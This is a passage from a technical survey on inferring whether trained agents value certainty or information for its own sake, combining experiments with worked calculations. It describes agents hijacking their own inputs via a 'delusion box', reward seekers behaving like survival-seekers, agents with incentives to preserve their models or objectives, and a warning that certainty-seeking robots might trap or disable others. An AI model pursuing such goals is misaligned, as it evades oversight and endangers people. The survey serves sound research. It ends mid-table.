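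Psychologists make a related distinction between primary and secondary rewards. A secondary reward has its effect because it predicts a primary one, and further learning weakens the effect if the prediction stops coming true. If developers freeze a network's weights after training, this fading can't be used to test whether the agent values certainty for itself, because any learned link between being sure and succeeding stays in place. The network may keep looking for information where the link no longer holds, so one episode of useless looking can't distinguish a goal of certainty from an outdated estimate that certainty leads to success. The estimate should matter mainly in situations that resemble training, whereas an agent with the goal should also find new ways to become certain in unfamiliar ones.

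### Which goals carry over from training

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. It can happen when two goals earn the same reward in training. For example, an agent rewarded only for reaching a red cross may have learned to go to red things, to crosses or to both.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this choice in 108 agents that moved through small mazes. Twelve agents learned to reach one object with a particular colour and shape. The other 96 then had a second stage of training, most with a different object. Brown and Young put every agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had given the agents no reason to choose consistently within unfamiliar pairs, but they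 mostly did. When each object was given a single score fitted to the other pairs, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of held-out pairs.

Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour, in line with earlier findings about this type of image-processing network. Preferences from the first stage often persisted through the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to prefer that feature more strongly and learned less about the new feature.

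The last result could matter for certainty because many tasks involve finding something out first, even though what counts as success varies, from choosing the correct side to writing a working program. If networks treat this shared step as the maze agents treated a shared colour or shape, repeated training could strengthen a preference for it. The persistence of such a preference would matter most in a language model whose developers first rewarded certainty or information and then rewarded only success.

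The comparison is weak in one respect, though. A network only has to recognise a colour or shape in its input, but to value certainty it would have to represent how sure it is and use that to choose among actions in general. Brown and Young's experiments don't show whether this is easier or harder to learn than a goal of succeeding, because they tested preferences for objects and their agents had no hidden fact to investigate.

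A direct test would train a network only on task success and then offer it information it couldn't use, at a small penalty. None of these experiments did that. Zheng and colleagues came closest to showing that task reward can produce a preference for information, but they built a separate network to hold that preference. The case for a goal of certainty in ordinary trained networks therefore rests on theory and analogy.

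The result of such a test would depend on the size of the penalty. At the sensor, an agent that puts a weight of 0.3 on information behaves in training exactly like one with no such goal. If there is no side to name, it values a first look at 0.3 × 0.131, or 0.039. It would therefore decline to look at the training penalty of 0.05, but would look if the penalty were 0.03.

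## How agents built to maximise certainty or knowledge behave

Researchers have built agents whose only reward is for certainty, information or predictable observations. Because the reward is known, analysts can see from the agents' behaviour what pursuing each goal can look like. Agents with these similar-sounding rewards behaved differently in the same environment, where one hid, another watched and another took control.

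### Three agents in two rooms

In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained agents in a small world called TwoRoom. The left room is empty. In the right room, coloured particles move and bounce off the walls. The agent sees only nearby cells and can "tag" a particle in view, which stops the particle permanently. In the larger version, the agent sees a 5×5 patch of a 15×15 world with five particles, and an episode lasts 100 steps. The environment itself gives no reward.

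One agent received more reward when its observations were less surprising, given what it had already observed in the episode. It often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving. A second agent was rewarded for gaining information about the hidden state. It found the particles and watched them, but didn't stop them. The third agent's reward, called IC2, was meant to minimise the entropy of its beliefs averaged over time. That agent found the particles and tagged them, after which it knew where they were without looking.

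Over 150 episodes from three training runs, Rhinehart and colleagues measured the share of particles tagged, the share in view and how widely the particles' true positions varied. The information-gain agent kept many particles in view but tagged few, and the surprise-minimising agent did little of either. In several environments, the IC2 agent performed nearly as well as expert policies that had access to hidden information.

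*SMiRL* (2019) introduced the surprise-minimising reward and used it in unstable environments, where an agent that does nothing soon meets something unexpected. Keeping observations predictable there takes skill. In TwoRoom, the agent can get the same reward just by staying in the empty room. Whether this reward produces skilled behaviour or hiding therefore depends on whether the agent can retreat to somewhere predictable.

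### Certainty at each step and certainty over time

Being certain at each moment is different from having beliefs that stay the same. Here bₜ is the agent's belief at step t, and b̄ₜ is the average of its beliefs so far. For the two-valued state of the running example, the table shows the long-run reward per step under three of the rewards in *Information is Power*, without any penalty for looking.

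| Reward | Formula | Known state that stays still | Known state that alternates | Agent that never looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | −H(bₜ) | 0 | 0 | −0.693 |
| Niche creation | Σₛ bₜ(s) ln b̄ₜ(s) | 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| IC2 | −D(bₜ‖b̄ₜ) | 0 | −0.693 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for certainty has no reason to stop a state that alternates predictably between left and right. Under niche creation, the alternation earns the same reward as knowing nothing, because the average belief is 0.5 in both cases, so the agent should lock the state if it can. If b̄ is the average belief over the whole episode, the niche-creation reward per step is exactly the negative entropy of b̄.

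IC2 adds the entropy of the current belief to niche creation, to encourage exploration. The combined reward is for closeness to a target belief, which is the agent's own average belief. Yet at the sensor, an agent that never looked would receive the highest possible reward. The agents in the experiments used learned, approximate beliefs and did look, so the formula alone may be a poor guide to what training with it produces.

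If the state switches sides at random, even the plain certainty reward favours locking it. Suppose the probability of a switch is 0.2 at each step. An agent that starts at 0.5 and looks at every step can never be more than 89.3% sure of either side, because the chance of a switch removes some of the certainty each reading adds, so its entropy stays above 0.339. If the agent locks the state, its entropy approaches zero as it keeps looking.

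An agent rewarded for information gain has the opposite incentive. It gains between 0.103 and 0.131 nats each time it looks at the switching state, for as long as it keeps looking, but at most 0.693 nats in total from a locked state. It therefore does better by leaving the state switching, as the second agent in TwoRoom did.

An agent's model also has to represent something before the agent can be uncertain about it. If the model doesn't represent the particles, an agent rewarded for certainty could stay where it is. Rhinehart and colleagues trained a separate policy to seek out whatever the model predicted badly, and used that policy's experience only to improve the model.

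### Monsters and a bouncing box

The second type of environment is an arena from the shooting game VizDoom. The agent stands in the middle, sees only what is in front of it, and can turn or shoot as monsters approach. The information-gain agent turned until a monster was close, then swung its view back and forth across it. The IC2 agent kept turning in one direction and reliably shot monsters. The niche-creation agent shot the first monsters it saw, then turned left and right over the area it had just cleared, which kept other monsters out of view. The certainty agent behaved similarly but killed fewer monsters.

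The IC2 agent never received the game's score, but an observer who saw it shooting monsters would naturally conclude that it was playing for the score. Goals about an agent's own beliefs can be hard to recognise when the easiest way for the agent to become certain is to do the task.

In the third environment, a box bounces around a room, and the agent can freeze it or block its path. The IC2 agent usually froze it. An agent rewarded for both niche creation and information gain tended to pin the box against a wall, where it kept bouncing between the wall and the agent. Both agents captured the box, and only how they captured it hinted at their different rewards. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that the second agent left the box some room to move because its movement provided more information.

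The paper warns that several robots with rewards like these might learn to trap or disable one another. An agent with such a reward might also trap or destroy living things, unless it expected cooperation to reduce its uncertainty more. The experiments don't show how likely this is elsewhere, since all three environments gave the agent an easy way to stop whatever it was uncertain about.

### Choosing one's own inputs

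An agent can also make its observations predictable by choosing them. It can do this with the delusion box, which Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) introduced and Hibbard wanted to guard against. The agent writes a program for the box, and the box applies that program to signals from the outside world before they reach the agent.

Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealised agents would use the box. All four are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its history, weights each by a prior probability and plans perfectly. No computer could run AIXI, so their conclusions rest on arguments about ideal agents.

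The reward seeker reads its reward from its observations, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It can't be sure in advance that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, it will start using the box by the time it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r̄), which is two-thirds when r̄ = 0.5.

The goal seeker receives a single reward when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the reward's value. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and the box can display the same observations in two, the box is the better choice once the probability that it will do so exceeds 2⁻⁸, or 1 in 256.

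The prediction seeker receives a reward of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to produce a simple sequence, because it might fail to predict signals from the real world.

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) proposes the knowledge seeker, an agent whose only goal is to explore its world fully. As Hibbard describes, it prefers histories it considered improbable, because they rule out more of the environments it thought possible. Once the agent knows about the box, a sequence it programmed itself can't rule out any possibilities for the world outside, and the box blocks the observations that could. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent won't consistently use the box. They argue this for a version that already knows the true environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly.

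The reward seeker can replace its reward signal and still observe everything else, but the goal seeker and prediction seeker have to overwrite their observations of the world. This difference matters if the environment can alter the agent's code. The reward seeker then acts like an agent whose only goal is survival, since it can collect the maximum reward as long as its code is intact. The prediction seeker also needs to survive, but watching for threats exposes it to observations it might fail to predict.

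None of these four agents is rewarded for certainty about a hidden state. An agent with that reward would gain nothing by making the sensor's display show "right", provided it took its own interference into account. The display would show "right" whichever side was correct, so the agent's belief would stay at 0.5. Using a delusion box therefore suggests a goal about observations, unless the agent also misinterprets what the box shows.

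### Getting stuck on noise

The knowledge seeker gets utility from improbable observations. This works as intended in a deterministic environment, where an observation can be improbable only because the agent has something to learn. In a noisy environment, an observation can also be improbable because it is random, so the agent can gain utility without learning anything.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) correct this in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* by rewarding the agent for information gain about which environment it is in. They show that the new agent doesn't treat noise as information, avoids traps it couldn't escape, and learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) call the older type entropy-seeking and the newer type information-seeking.

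The entropy of a reading from the noisy sensor is the information gain plus the entropy the reading would still have if the agent already knew the state. The second part comes from noise, and with 75% accuracy it is always 0.562 nats.

| Belief in right | Entropy of the next reading | Information gain | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.131 | 0.562 |
| 0.75 | 0.662 | 0.099 | 0.562 |
| 0.9 | 0.611 | 0.049 | 0.562 |
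| 1 | 0.562 | 0 | 0.562 |

With a penalty of 0.05 per look, the information seeker eventually stops looking, but the entropy seeker never stops, even if it is certain of the answer, because each reading is still worth 0.562 to it.

In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) tested approximate versions of these agents in a maze on a 10×10 grid. When a tile near the start produced random observations, the entropy seekers stayed to watch it, while the information seeker explored as usual. In a maze where the main source of noise was a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time, the information seeker visited 98.8% of the reachable cells in 200 steps, and two entropy seekers visited 86.9% and 72.7%. The 72.7% figure may partly reflect a planning problem, because the planner required utility to have an upper limit and that agent's utility had none.

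In another version, the dispenser's location was the only thing the agents didn't know. Once the information seeker found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn and wandered at random. The entropy seekers stayed at the dispenser because its irregular payouts were the only noise left. They collected more reward than an agent designed to maximise reward, which Aslanides couldn't explain. An observer would probably have mistaken them for reward seekers.

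An information-seeking agent can be recognised when it leaves a source of reward to keep exploring. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes one that found the reward dispenser in a maze while there was still more to learn, and left it to explore the rest.

Noise also traps agents that learn with neural networks and receive a curiosity bonus for prediction errors or novelty. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent can switch on. *CIG* (2026) builds environments like the latter, in which an action useless for the task fills part of the agent's view with new random content. The agent controls when the content changes but not what appears. An observer could easily mistake its repeated use of that action for an interest in control.

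In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with a novelty bonus spent two to four times as long in a room with a noisy television as an agent trying to reach a goal. The agent with the bonus kept returning to the room after it had found the goal. The television lowered the two agents' success rates by similar amounts, about 11% and 8%, so the time they spent in the room was a better way to tell them apart than their success at the task.

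A common remedy is to reward the agent for improving its predictions rather than for making errors. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes this as rewarding what the agent is coming to understand instead of what surprises it. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares the two rewards on a 30×30 grid where half the cells show random pixels. Rewarding errors left the agent's model with an error of 7.11, close to the 7.07 expected from pure noise. An early form of the improvement reward left it with an error of 2.94.

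Rewarding information gain protects an agent from noise only if the noise doesn't keep changing what the agent is trying to learn. The information-gain agent in VizDoom was rewarded for learning the current state, and each random movement of a monster gave it something new to learn. An agent rewarded for learning how monsters move would eventually stop watching them. So an agent that keeps watching something random may be seeking improbable observations, or it may be trying to track a state that keeps changing.

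### Changing how beliefs update

An agent might also become surer by changing its own model. Suppose the agent at the sensor could make itself treat each reading as 99% accurate. One reading would then move its belief from 0.5 to 0.99 and reduce the belief's entropy by 0.637 nats instead of 0.131, even though the reading would be no more reliable.

The agent would want this change if its reward depends on whatever belief it holds later. It gains nothing from the change if it instead evaluates the future using the belief that its present model would form from the same reading.

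Everitt and colleagues analyse agents of the second type. When such an agent plans, it assumes that its later self will choose actions using whatever model it has by then. A later self with a different model might pursue a different objective, so the agent may have an incentive to preserve its present model. It could also protect its objective by ensuring that any change to the model comes with a matching change to the reward function.

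Another agent plans as though its present model will guide all its later actions, even if the model is going to change. It therefore has no incentive to influence the model, either to protect it or to corrupt it. Both results assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues derive them from causal diagrams, which can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. The first result is therefore only that the agent "may" want to preserve its model.

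Protecting its model is weak evidence that an agent wants certainty, because other goals defined over beliefs can create the same incentive. Making itself overconfident would be stronger evidence, since an agent that wanted accurate beliefs would normally avoid doing so. This would count only if the overconfidence resulted from the agent's own choice. In language models trained with certainty rewards, the training process changes the probabilities instead.

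### Recognising each goal from outside

An agent built to maximise certainty can gather information, keep the world from changing, avoid whatever is unpredictable or change how it updates its beliefs. Its choice depends on which is easiest and on exactly what it is rewarded for being certain about. An analyst who checks only for information gathering could miss an agent that avoids or removes what it can't predict. An agent rewarded for learning instead seeks out what it doesn't know, and once it has understood one thing, it has a reason to move on to another.

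The table lists tendencies, assuming that the agent can do each of these things, that it updates its beliefs correctly and that no task reward outweighs the goal. Some entries follow from the calculations above rather than from experiments.

| What the agent is rewarded for | Something that moves unpredictably | Pure noise in its observations | When nothing is left to learn | A box that lets it choose its inputs |
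|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reward signal it observes | Follows the reward | Ignores it unless it brings reward | Keeps collecting reward | Uses it |
| Predictable observations | Keeps it out of view | Avoids it | Stays somewhere quiet | Uses it |
| Certainty about the current state | Finds it, and stops it if possible | Gains nothing from it | Leaves predictable changes alone | Gains nothing from it |
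| Beliefs that are certain and stay the same | Finds it and stops it | Gains nothing from it | Stops predictable changes too | Gains nothing from it |
| Information about the current state | Finds it and watches it move | Gains nothing from it | Loses interest | Gains nothing from it |
| Improbable observations | Seeks it out | Stays with it | Looks for noise | Avoids relying on it |
| Information about how the environment works | Watches until it has learned the pattern | Ignores it | Wanders at random | Avoids relying on it |

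## Estimating an agent's beliefs, planning horizon and costs

The researchers in the experiments above knew each agent's reward because they chose it. An analyst studying a trained agent has to infer the reward from its behaviour, and can't evaluate a belief-dependent reward without a rough estimate of the agent's beliefs. The analyst also needs to know how far ahead the agent plans and how heavily its reward penalises looking, because a mistake about either can make the agent seem to value information for its own sake.

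Adding a choice to the running example shows the difficulty. After looking, the agent takes either a risky option, which pays 1 if the state is right and −4 if it is left, or a safe option, which pays 0. At belief b the risky option has an expected payoff of 5b − 4, so it is worth taking only when b is above 0.8. Suppose the agent sees one "right" reading and takes the risky option. A correct update puts its belief at 0.75, where the expected payoff is −0.25. The choice alone fits two explanations. The agent may think the sensor is 90% accurate, which would put its belief at 0.9. Or it may mind the loss less than the designer intended, since at a belief of 0.75 any loss smaller than 3 would justify the risk.

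Estimates of the weight w on information gain are just as sensitive. At a penalty of 0.05, the threshold of 0.38 for a look the agent can't use assumes that the agent knows the sensor's true accuracy. If it thinks the sensor is 90% accurate, it expects to gain 0.368 nats instead of 0.131, so a weight of 0.14 is enough to make it look.

### Assuming that the agent's beliefs are correct

The simplest approach is to calculate the agent's belief with Bayes' rule, using the sensor's true accuracy and the readings the agent received. This adds no parameters to estimate. It is reasonable for an agent that has trained for a long time in the test environment, since wrong beliefs would have lowered its reward there.

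Choi and Kim assume that the agent acts optimally and that the analyst knows everything except the reward: how the world changes, how the sensor works and what the agent believed at the start. In one version of their method, the agent's policy is a graph in which each node gives an action and each possible observation leads to another node. The inferred reward must make this policy do at least as well as policies that differ from it slightly. For one problem with 20 states, the most direct version would have to compare the policy with 4.63 × 10¹⁵ alternatives. A theorem from POMDP planning cut this to 3,260, and the calculation took about six seconds.

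This version was tested on five small problems. In four, planning with the inferred reward produced a policy that earned as much true reward as the original agent's policy. In the fifth, where a rover inspects rocks with a noisy sensor, the values of the two policies differed by 13.42.

One of the four successes, the Heaven/Hell problem, shows that gathering information can look like a goal in itself even when the agent's beliefs are known exactly. The agent doesn't know which of two squares is heaven, with a reward of 1, and which is hell, with a reward of −1, but it can find out by visiting a priest on another square. The true reward gives nothing for visiting the priest. The inferred reward gives 1 for moves along the agent's route, including the steps towards the priest. It leads to behaviour as good as the true reward does, but someone who read it as the agent's goal would wrongly conclude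 that the agent values visiting the priest for its own sake.

Choi and Kim judge an inferred reward by the behaviour it produces, because being numerically close to the true reward doesn't guarantee a good policy. In their tiger problem example, a reward that gives the agent 3.05 for listening instead of −1 leads to a worse policy than an alternative that is numerically further from the true reward but produces exactly the right policy. Judging a reward by behaviour doesn't show why the agent listens, though.

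### Fitting beliefs and rewards together

If the agent's beliefs about the world may be wrong, the analyst can estimate them along with the reward. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes a Bayesian version of this approach that scores each combination of a goal and a belief. The score is higher if the combination predicts the agent's actions well, if the belief is plausible given what the agent saw, and if the combination was likely to begin with.

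Inverse rational control estimates both the reward and the world model of an agent that is rational but not optimal, meaning that it makes the best choices according to its own model of the world, which may be wrong. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, warn that estimating the two together is in general ill-posed because there are too many solutions. They make the problem manageable by assuming that the agent knows the basic structure of the task and is wrong only about certain numbers, such as how noisy its senses are.

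Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in a later paper of the same title, put all the unknown numbers into one list, θ. It covers the agent's reward, its assumptions about its senses and its assumptions about how the world responds to its actions. They first train a neural network to act well for any θ, by giving it θ as an input and changing θ in every episode. This saves solving a new planning problem for each guess. They then search for the θ that makes the observed actions most likely. Since the analyst can't see the agent's readings, a program generates many sequences of readings that the agent might have received, works out the belief after each, and chooses

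θ̂ = argmax_θ Σₗ Σₜ [ ln O(oₜ⁽ˡ⁾ | sₜ; θ) + ln π(aₜ | bₜ⁽ˡ⁾; θ) ]

Here l indexes the generated sequences and t indexes the time steps. The first term measures how plausible the readings are for an agent with those senses, and the second measures how likely the observed actions are given the resulting beliefs. The program repeats the process with the new θ until the estimate converges.

The test task comes from neuroscience. A "firefly" blinks briefly on a plain, and the agent must travel to where it was and stop, judging its own movement from the passing ground. Kwon and colleagues closely recovered the settings of simulated agents from 500 trips, each with about 5 to 15 time points. Daptardar and colleagues also found that the estimated beliefs closely matched the simulated agents' real ones, including how uncertain the agents were about the firefly's position.

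These are good results for agents of the kind the method assumes. The simulated agents came from the same family of models as the analyst's candidates, and Daptardar and colleagues note that a good fit to a real agent wouldn't show that the agent belongs to that family. In Kwon and colleagues' formulas, the reward at a belief is the average, under that belief, of a reward on states. No model in that family could accurately describe an agent that liked certainty, and fitting one would probably attribute odd assumptions about its senses to the agent instead.

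There is also a more basic limit on what an observer can infer about an agent's model of the world, even when the observer knows its payoffs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly what each one does to its patients. The observer wants to predict its choice for patients whose blood pressure another drug has altered. The better treatment for these patients differs between two models that agree on everything observed so far. If a good outcome counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, the system's expected advantage from the second treatment ranges from −0.4 to 0.8 across all the models that fit the observations. More observations of the same kind would not narrow that range.

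### Separating poor perception from a liking for the light

*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) covers the case most relevant here, in which an agent moves partly to see better and partly to get somewhere. The analyst observes only where the agent goes, and has to estimate its goals and how well it sees.

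Their method keeps a probability distribution over the agent's hidden belief and updates it after every move. In a simple version with the noisy sensor, suppose the state is right and the analyst sees the agent look but doesn't see the reading, which was "right" with probability 0.75. Suppose also that, under a candidate reward, the agent would look again 90% of the time after "right" and 40% of the time after "left". A second look then has a likelihood of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.775. If the agent does look again, the probability that its first reading was "right" rises to 0.675 / 0.775, or about 0.87, and the analyst uses that figure in the next step. Straub and colleagues do the same for continuous positions by approximating the distributions with bell curves.

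On four tasks, including reaching with a jointed arm and walking to a target, the method's median error in the estimated settings was between 11% and 41%. The median error was between 93% and 382% for a standard form of IRL that models the agent's choices as partly random but doesn't model what the agent can see.

They then used a test called the light-dark domain. An agent must finish at a target, but it senses its position accurately only near a light on the other side of the room. The noise in its readings has a standard deviation of σ|x − 5|, where x is its horizontal position and the light is at 5. Its total cost is

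J = (distance from the target at the end)² + Σ [ ½u² + c(x − 5)² ]

where u is the effort of moving. If c is zero, the agent has no liking for the light and goes there only to find out where it is. If c is positive, it also likes being near the light. Straub and colleagues simulated an agent with c = 0 and σ = 0.2, which went to the light first and then to the target. Their method correctly estimated almost no liking for the light and roughly the right σ. The standard method concluded that the agent wanted to be on that side of the room.

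The advantage looks smaller in a wider test of 100 randomly chosen settings. The two methods estimated c about equally well, and the belief-tracking method was more variable in locating the target, but the standard method failed completely at estimating σ. So there is strong evidence that tracking beliefs reveals how well an agent sees, but weaker evidence that it improves estimates of what the agent likes.

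In two further simulations, the effect of c depended on the planner. One planner accounted for how its uncertainty would change along the way. It went to the light even when c was zero, and making c positive barely changed its path. The other planned over all 50 steps but ignored future changes in its uncertainty, and it went to the light only when c was positive. An analyst who assumed the wrong planner could therefore confuse a useful detour with a liking. In the main tests, the fitted model and the simulated agent used the same type of planner.

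A liking for the light is also a state-based preference, because it concerns where the agent is. The light-dark test didn't include an agent that valued certainty about its position, though such an agent would also have gone to the light. Straub and colleagues call their method a first step towards distinguishing moves made for information from moves made for the task. They expect it to work poorly when a belief has several peaks or there are many settings to estimate. With the two-state sensor, an analyst can avoid the first problem by listing every possible belief.

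### Reading beliefs from activations or asking for them

All of these methods either assume the agent's beliefs or infer them from the behaviour to be explained. If the agent is a trained network, the analyst can also look inside it for evidence of its beliefs. Pitkow describes combining both kinds of evidence for an artificial neural network trained to forage. The researchers inferred the network's beliefs from its behaviour, then found where its internal activity represented them.

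Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to infer the beliefs of GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, as it moved through mazes described in text. They trained probes, small classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input, to predict whether each cell of the maze held a wall, open floor, the agent or the goal. The best kind of probe was correct about 70 to 76% of the time. It identified walls poorly, but it usually placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions.

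On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the maze the probe decoded, so wrong maps may explain some of the model's mistakes. Some of these matches could be luck, since two of the four directions often lead towards the goal in an open maze. Overall, the model's moves fit the decoded map less well than the true one, with 82.5% of all moves being best on the decoded map and 86.9% on the true map. Wrong maps also can't explain every detour. When the maze contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, perhaps because keys matter in the games described in its training data.

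For reward inference, an analyst could put the probe's estimate into the choice model in place of the calculated belief. That would avoid assuming that the agent reasons correctly, but the estimate has weaknesses of its own:

- The probe's accuracy fell from 75% before the model reasoned in words to 60% afterwards, so the result depends on when the analyst reads the activations.
- Changing the activations altered the model's moves only when Arghal and colleagues changed all layers at once. The information a probe finds in one layer may therefore not be what drives the choice.
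- The model could see the whole maze. Arghal and colleagues chose this setting partly because language models, including leading ones, did badly when they could see only part of it. The probes therefore recovered a blurred picture of visible facts, and nobody has shown in this work that they can recover uncertainty about a hidden one.

To test for a certainty reward, the analyst also needs to know how confident the agent is in its best guess. If a probe gives "right" a probability of 0.75, the agent may be 75% sure, or it may be certain and the probe inaccurate. The analyst would have to calibrate the probe on cases where the agent's uncertainty is known from another source.

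Asking the agent for a probability takes less work and doesn't require access to its activations. But training also shapes the reply, which may differ from whatever guides the agent's choices. The analyst can check the reply by offering the agent bets. Suppose the payoffs make a risky option worth taking only when the agent's probability is above 0.8. An agent that reports 0.75 and still takes the option has either misreported its belief or values the payoffs differently than the analyst thinks.

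### How a short horizon hides behind a liking for information

An analyst who knows an agent's beliefs exactly can still mistake its planning horizon for its goal. In the example of the risky and safe options, suppose the agent can take at most two looks at 0.05 each and knows the sensor is 75% accurate. One look never changes the choice, because it moves the belief to 0.75 at most and the risky option needs 0.8, but two "right" readings do, because they raise the belief to 0.9, where the risky option is worth 0.5.

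An agent that plans two steps ahead takes the first look even if it has no liking for information itself. After one "right" reading, a second look gives "right" again with probability 0.625, so the second look is worth 0.625 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.2625. After "left", a second look can only return the belief to 0.5, so the agent stops and takes the safe option. The first reading is "right" half the time, so the first look is worth 0.5 × 0.2625 − 0.05, or +0.081.

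An agent that plans one step ahead values the first look only for the information itself. The net value is 0.131w − 0.05, so the agent looks only if its weight w is above 0.38. If the first reading is "right", a second look is worthwhile at any weight, because one more reading can now change the agent's choice. If the first reading is "left", the agent looks again only if 0.099w exceeds 0.05, so w must be above 0.50.

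| What the agent does | Weight if it plans one step ahead | Weight if it plans two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Never looks | Below 0.38 | Impossible unless it dislikes information |
| Looks, and looks again only after "right" | 0.38 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |
| Looks twice whichever reading comes first | Above 0.50 | Above 0.50 |

In the middle row, the two planners take the same looks and make the same final choices after every sequence of readings. An analyst who assumes a horizon of one would conclude that the agent must value information for its own sake, even though the same record is consistent with an agent that has a horizon of two and places no such value on information. These two explanations are easy to confuse in trained agents because a bonus for information can make up for a short horizon during training.

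A mistaken belief about the sensor also produces the same behaviour. Suppose the agent plans one step ahead, puts no weight on information and thinks the sensor is 90% accurate. It expects one "right" reading to raise its belief to 0.9, so the first look seems worth 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.20. It looks again after "right", because a contradictory reading would save it from a bad bet, but stops after "left". Any assumed accuracy from about 0.82 to 0.98 gives this result.

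If the agent's choices are somewhat random, how often it looks is another clue. The table shows how often each agent would look rather than take its best alternative if β = 10.

| Agent | First look | Second look after "right" | Second look after "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans two steps, no weight on information | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Plans one step, weight of 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Plans one step, thinks the sensor is 90% accurate | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.38 |

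These differences would be detectable with enough episodes. They shrink as the agent more reliably takes the option it values more, and if it always did so, no number of episodes would distinguish the three explanations.

### What to measure separately

The analyst needs separate estimates of four things before concluding that an agent gathers information because it values information for its own sake. One is the choice precision β, which the analyst can estimate from repeated choices in which the agent knows each option's payoff and has nothing to find out.

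The agent's own cost of looking must also be estimated, because it may differ from the penalty the designer set. A look the agent can't use is worth its information gain times w, the agent's weight on information, minus the cost c. An agent that still looks at a belief of 0.75 but stops at 0.9 has a ratio c/w between 0.049 and 0.099. If c is 0.05, w is between 0.50 and 1.03, but if c is 0.01, w is between 0.10 and 0.21. Offering the agent looks at a blank display would measure c separately, because those looks give no information. Thinking can also have a cost. *Frugal inference for control* models an agent with a cost on the information its belief holds about the world, to reflect the time, memory and energy that inference takes. For a single look, an agent with a cost of k per nat and a liking for information of w per nat acts on the difference, w − k, so it could like information without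 its behavior ever showing it.

Researchers need to check the agent's assumptions about the sensor separately, using its stated probabilities, its activations or the bets it accepts after a fixed set of readings.

The last thing to estimate is the planning horizon, and measuring it in a task where everything is visible isn't enough. The second planner in Straub and colleagues' simulations planned 50 steps ahead and still ignored what it would learn on the way. The analyst has to find out whether the agent foresees its own future readings, for example by allowing it only one look. The two-step planner would then not look at all, the agent that likes information would look and take the safe option, and the agent that overrates its sensor would take the risky option after a single "right".

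## Choosing test situations that separate the three kinds of reward

An agent that wants to succeed and an agent that wants to be sure both gather information when it helps with the task. To tell them apart, an analyst can offer a reading that can't change any later choice or payoff, and see whether the agent will give anything up to get it.

### Why a useless reading separates the rewards

Suppose the agent at the sensor never names a side, and a look is free. If it has a state-based reward R(s), its expected reward after the look is an average over the possible readings:

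Σₒ Pr(o | b) Σₛ bᵒ(s) R(s) = Σₛ b(s) R(s)

Here bᵒ is the belief after reading o. The equation holds because the possible new beliefs average to the old one. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, state this property for any source of information. The agent is therefore indifferent to looking when there is no penalty, and won't look when there is even a tiny one.

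With a convex belief-dependent reward ρ, Jensen's inequality applies instead:

Σₒ Pr(o | b) ρ(bᵒ) ≥ ρ(Σₒ Pr(o | b) bᵒ) = ρ(b)

An agent with a convex reward therefore wants to look, and will give up other reward to do so, up to the amount by which it expects looking to raise its belief reward. If it puts a weight w on negative entropy, that amount is 0.131w for the first look. A concave reward reverses the inequality, so the agent refuses a free look and would even give up other reward to avoid one.

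The difference can also be zero for a convex reward, wherever the reward is a straight line between the possible new beliefs. One refusal therefore doesn't rule out every belief-dependent reward, and the analyst should repeat the offer at several starting beliefs. For example, suppose an agent receives 1 if it ends up more than 80% sure. At a belief of 0.5, it won't give up any reward for a single look. At 0.75 it will give up as much as 0.625, and at 0.9 it refuses even a free look. *Information Greenhouse* (2024), which models people who avoid medical tests, describes a similar reversal. With a reward curve that is concave at low values and convex at high ones, the same person avoids a fully revealing test at a prior of 1/4 and wants it at 3/4.

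The analyst can set the starting belief by giving the agent a fixed set of readings before it makes any choice. This also helps to separate information from reward. In *Independent and interacting value systems for reward and information in the human brain*, Cogliati Dezza, Cleeremans and colleagues (2022) simulated a learner with one system for reward and another for information. The two signals were correlated, so both systems seemed to respond to both signals when the researchers analysed each signal alone. This false overlap disappeared once they controlled for the correlation. In their card game, people had to draw six times from decks the experimenters picked before they could choose freely.

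### Five tests at the sensor

The table gives predictions for five tests in which the agent never names a side. The predictions apply to an agent that updates its beliefs correctly, has a goal strong enough to justify what it gives up, and learns nothing that will be useful later.

| What the agent is rewarded for | Useless look at a price | Scrambled display at the same price | Freezing a drifting state | Endless noise | Becoming overconfident |
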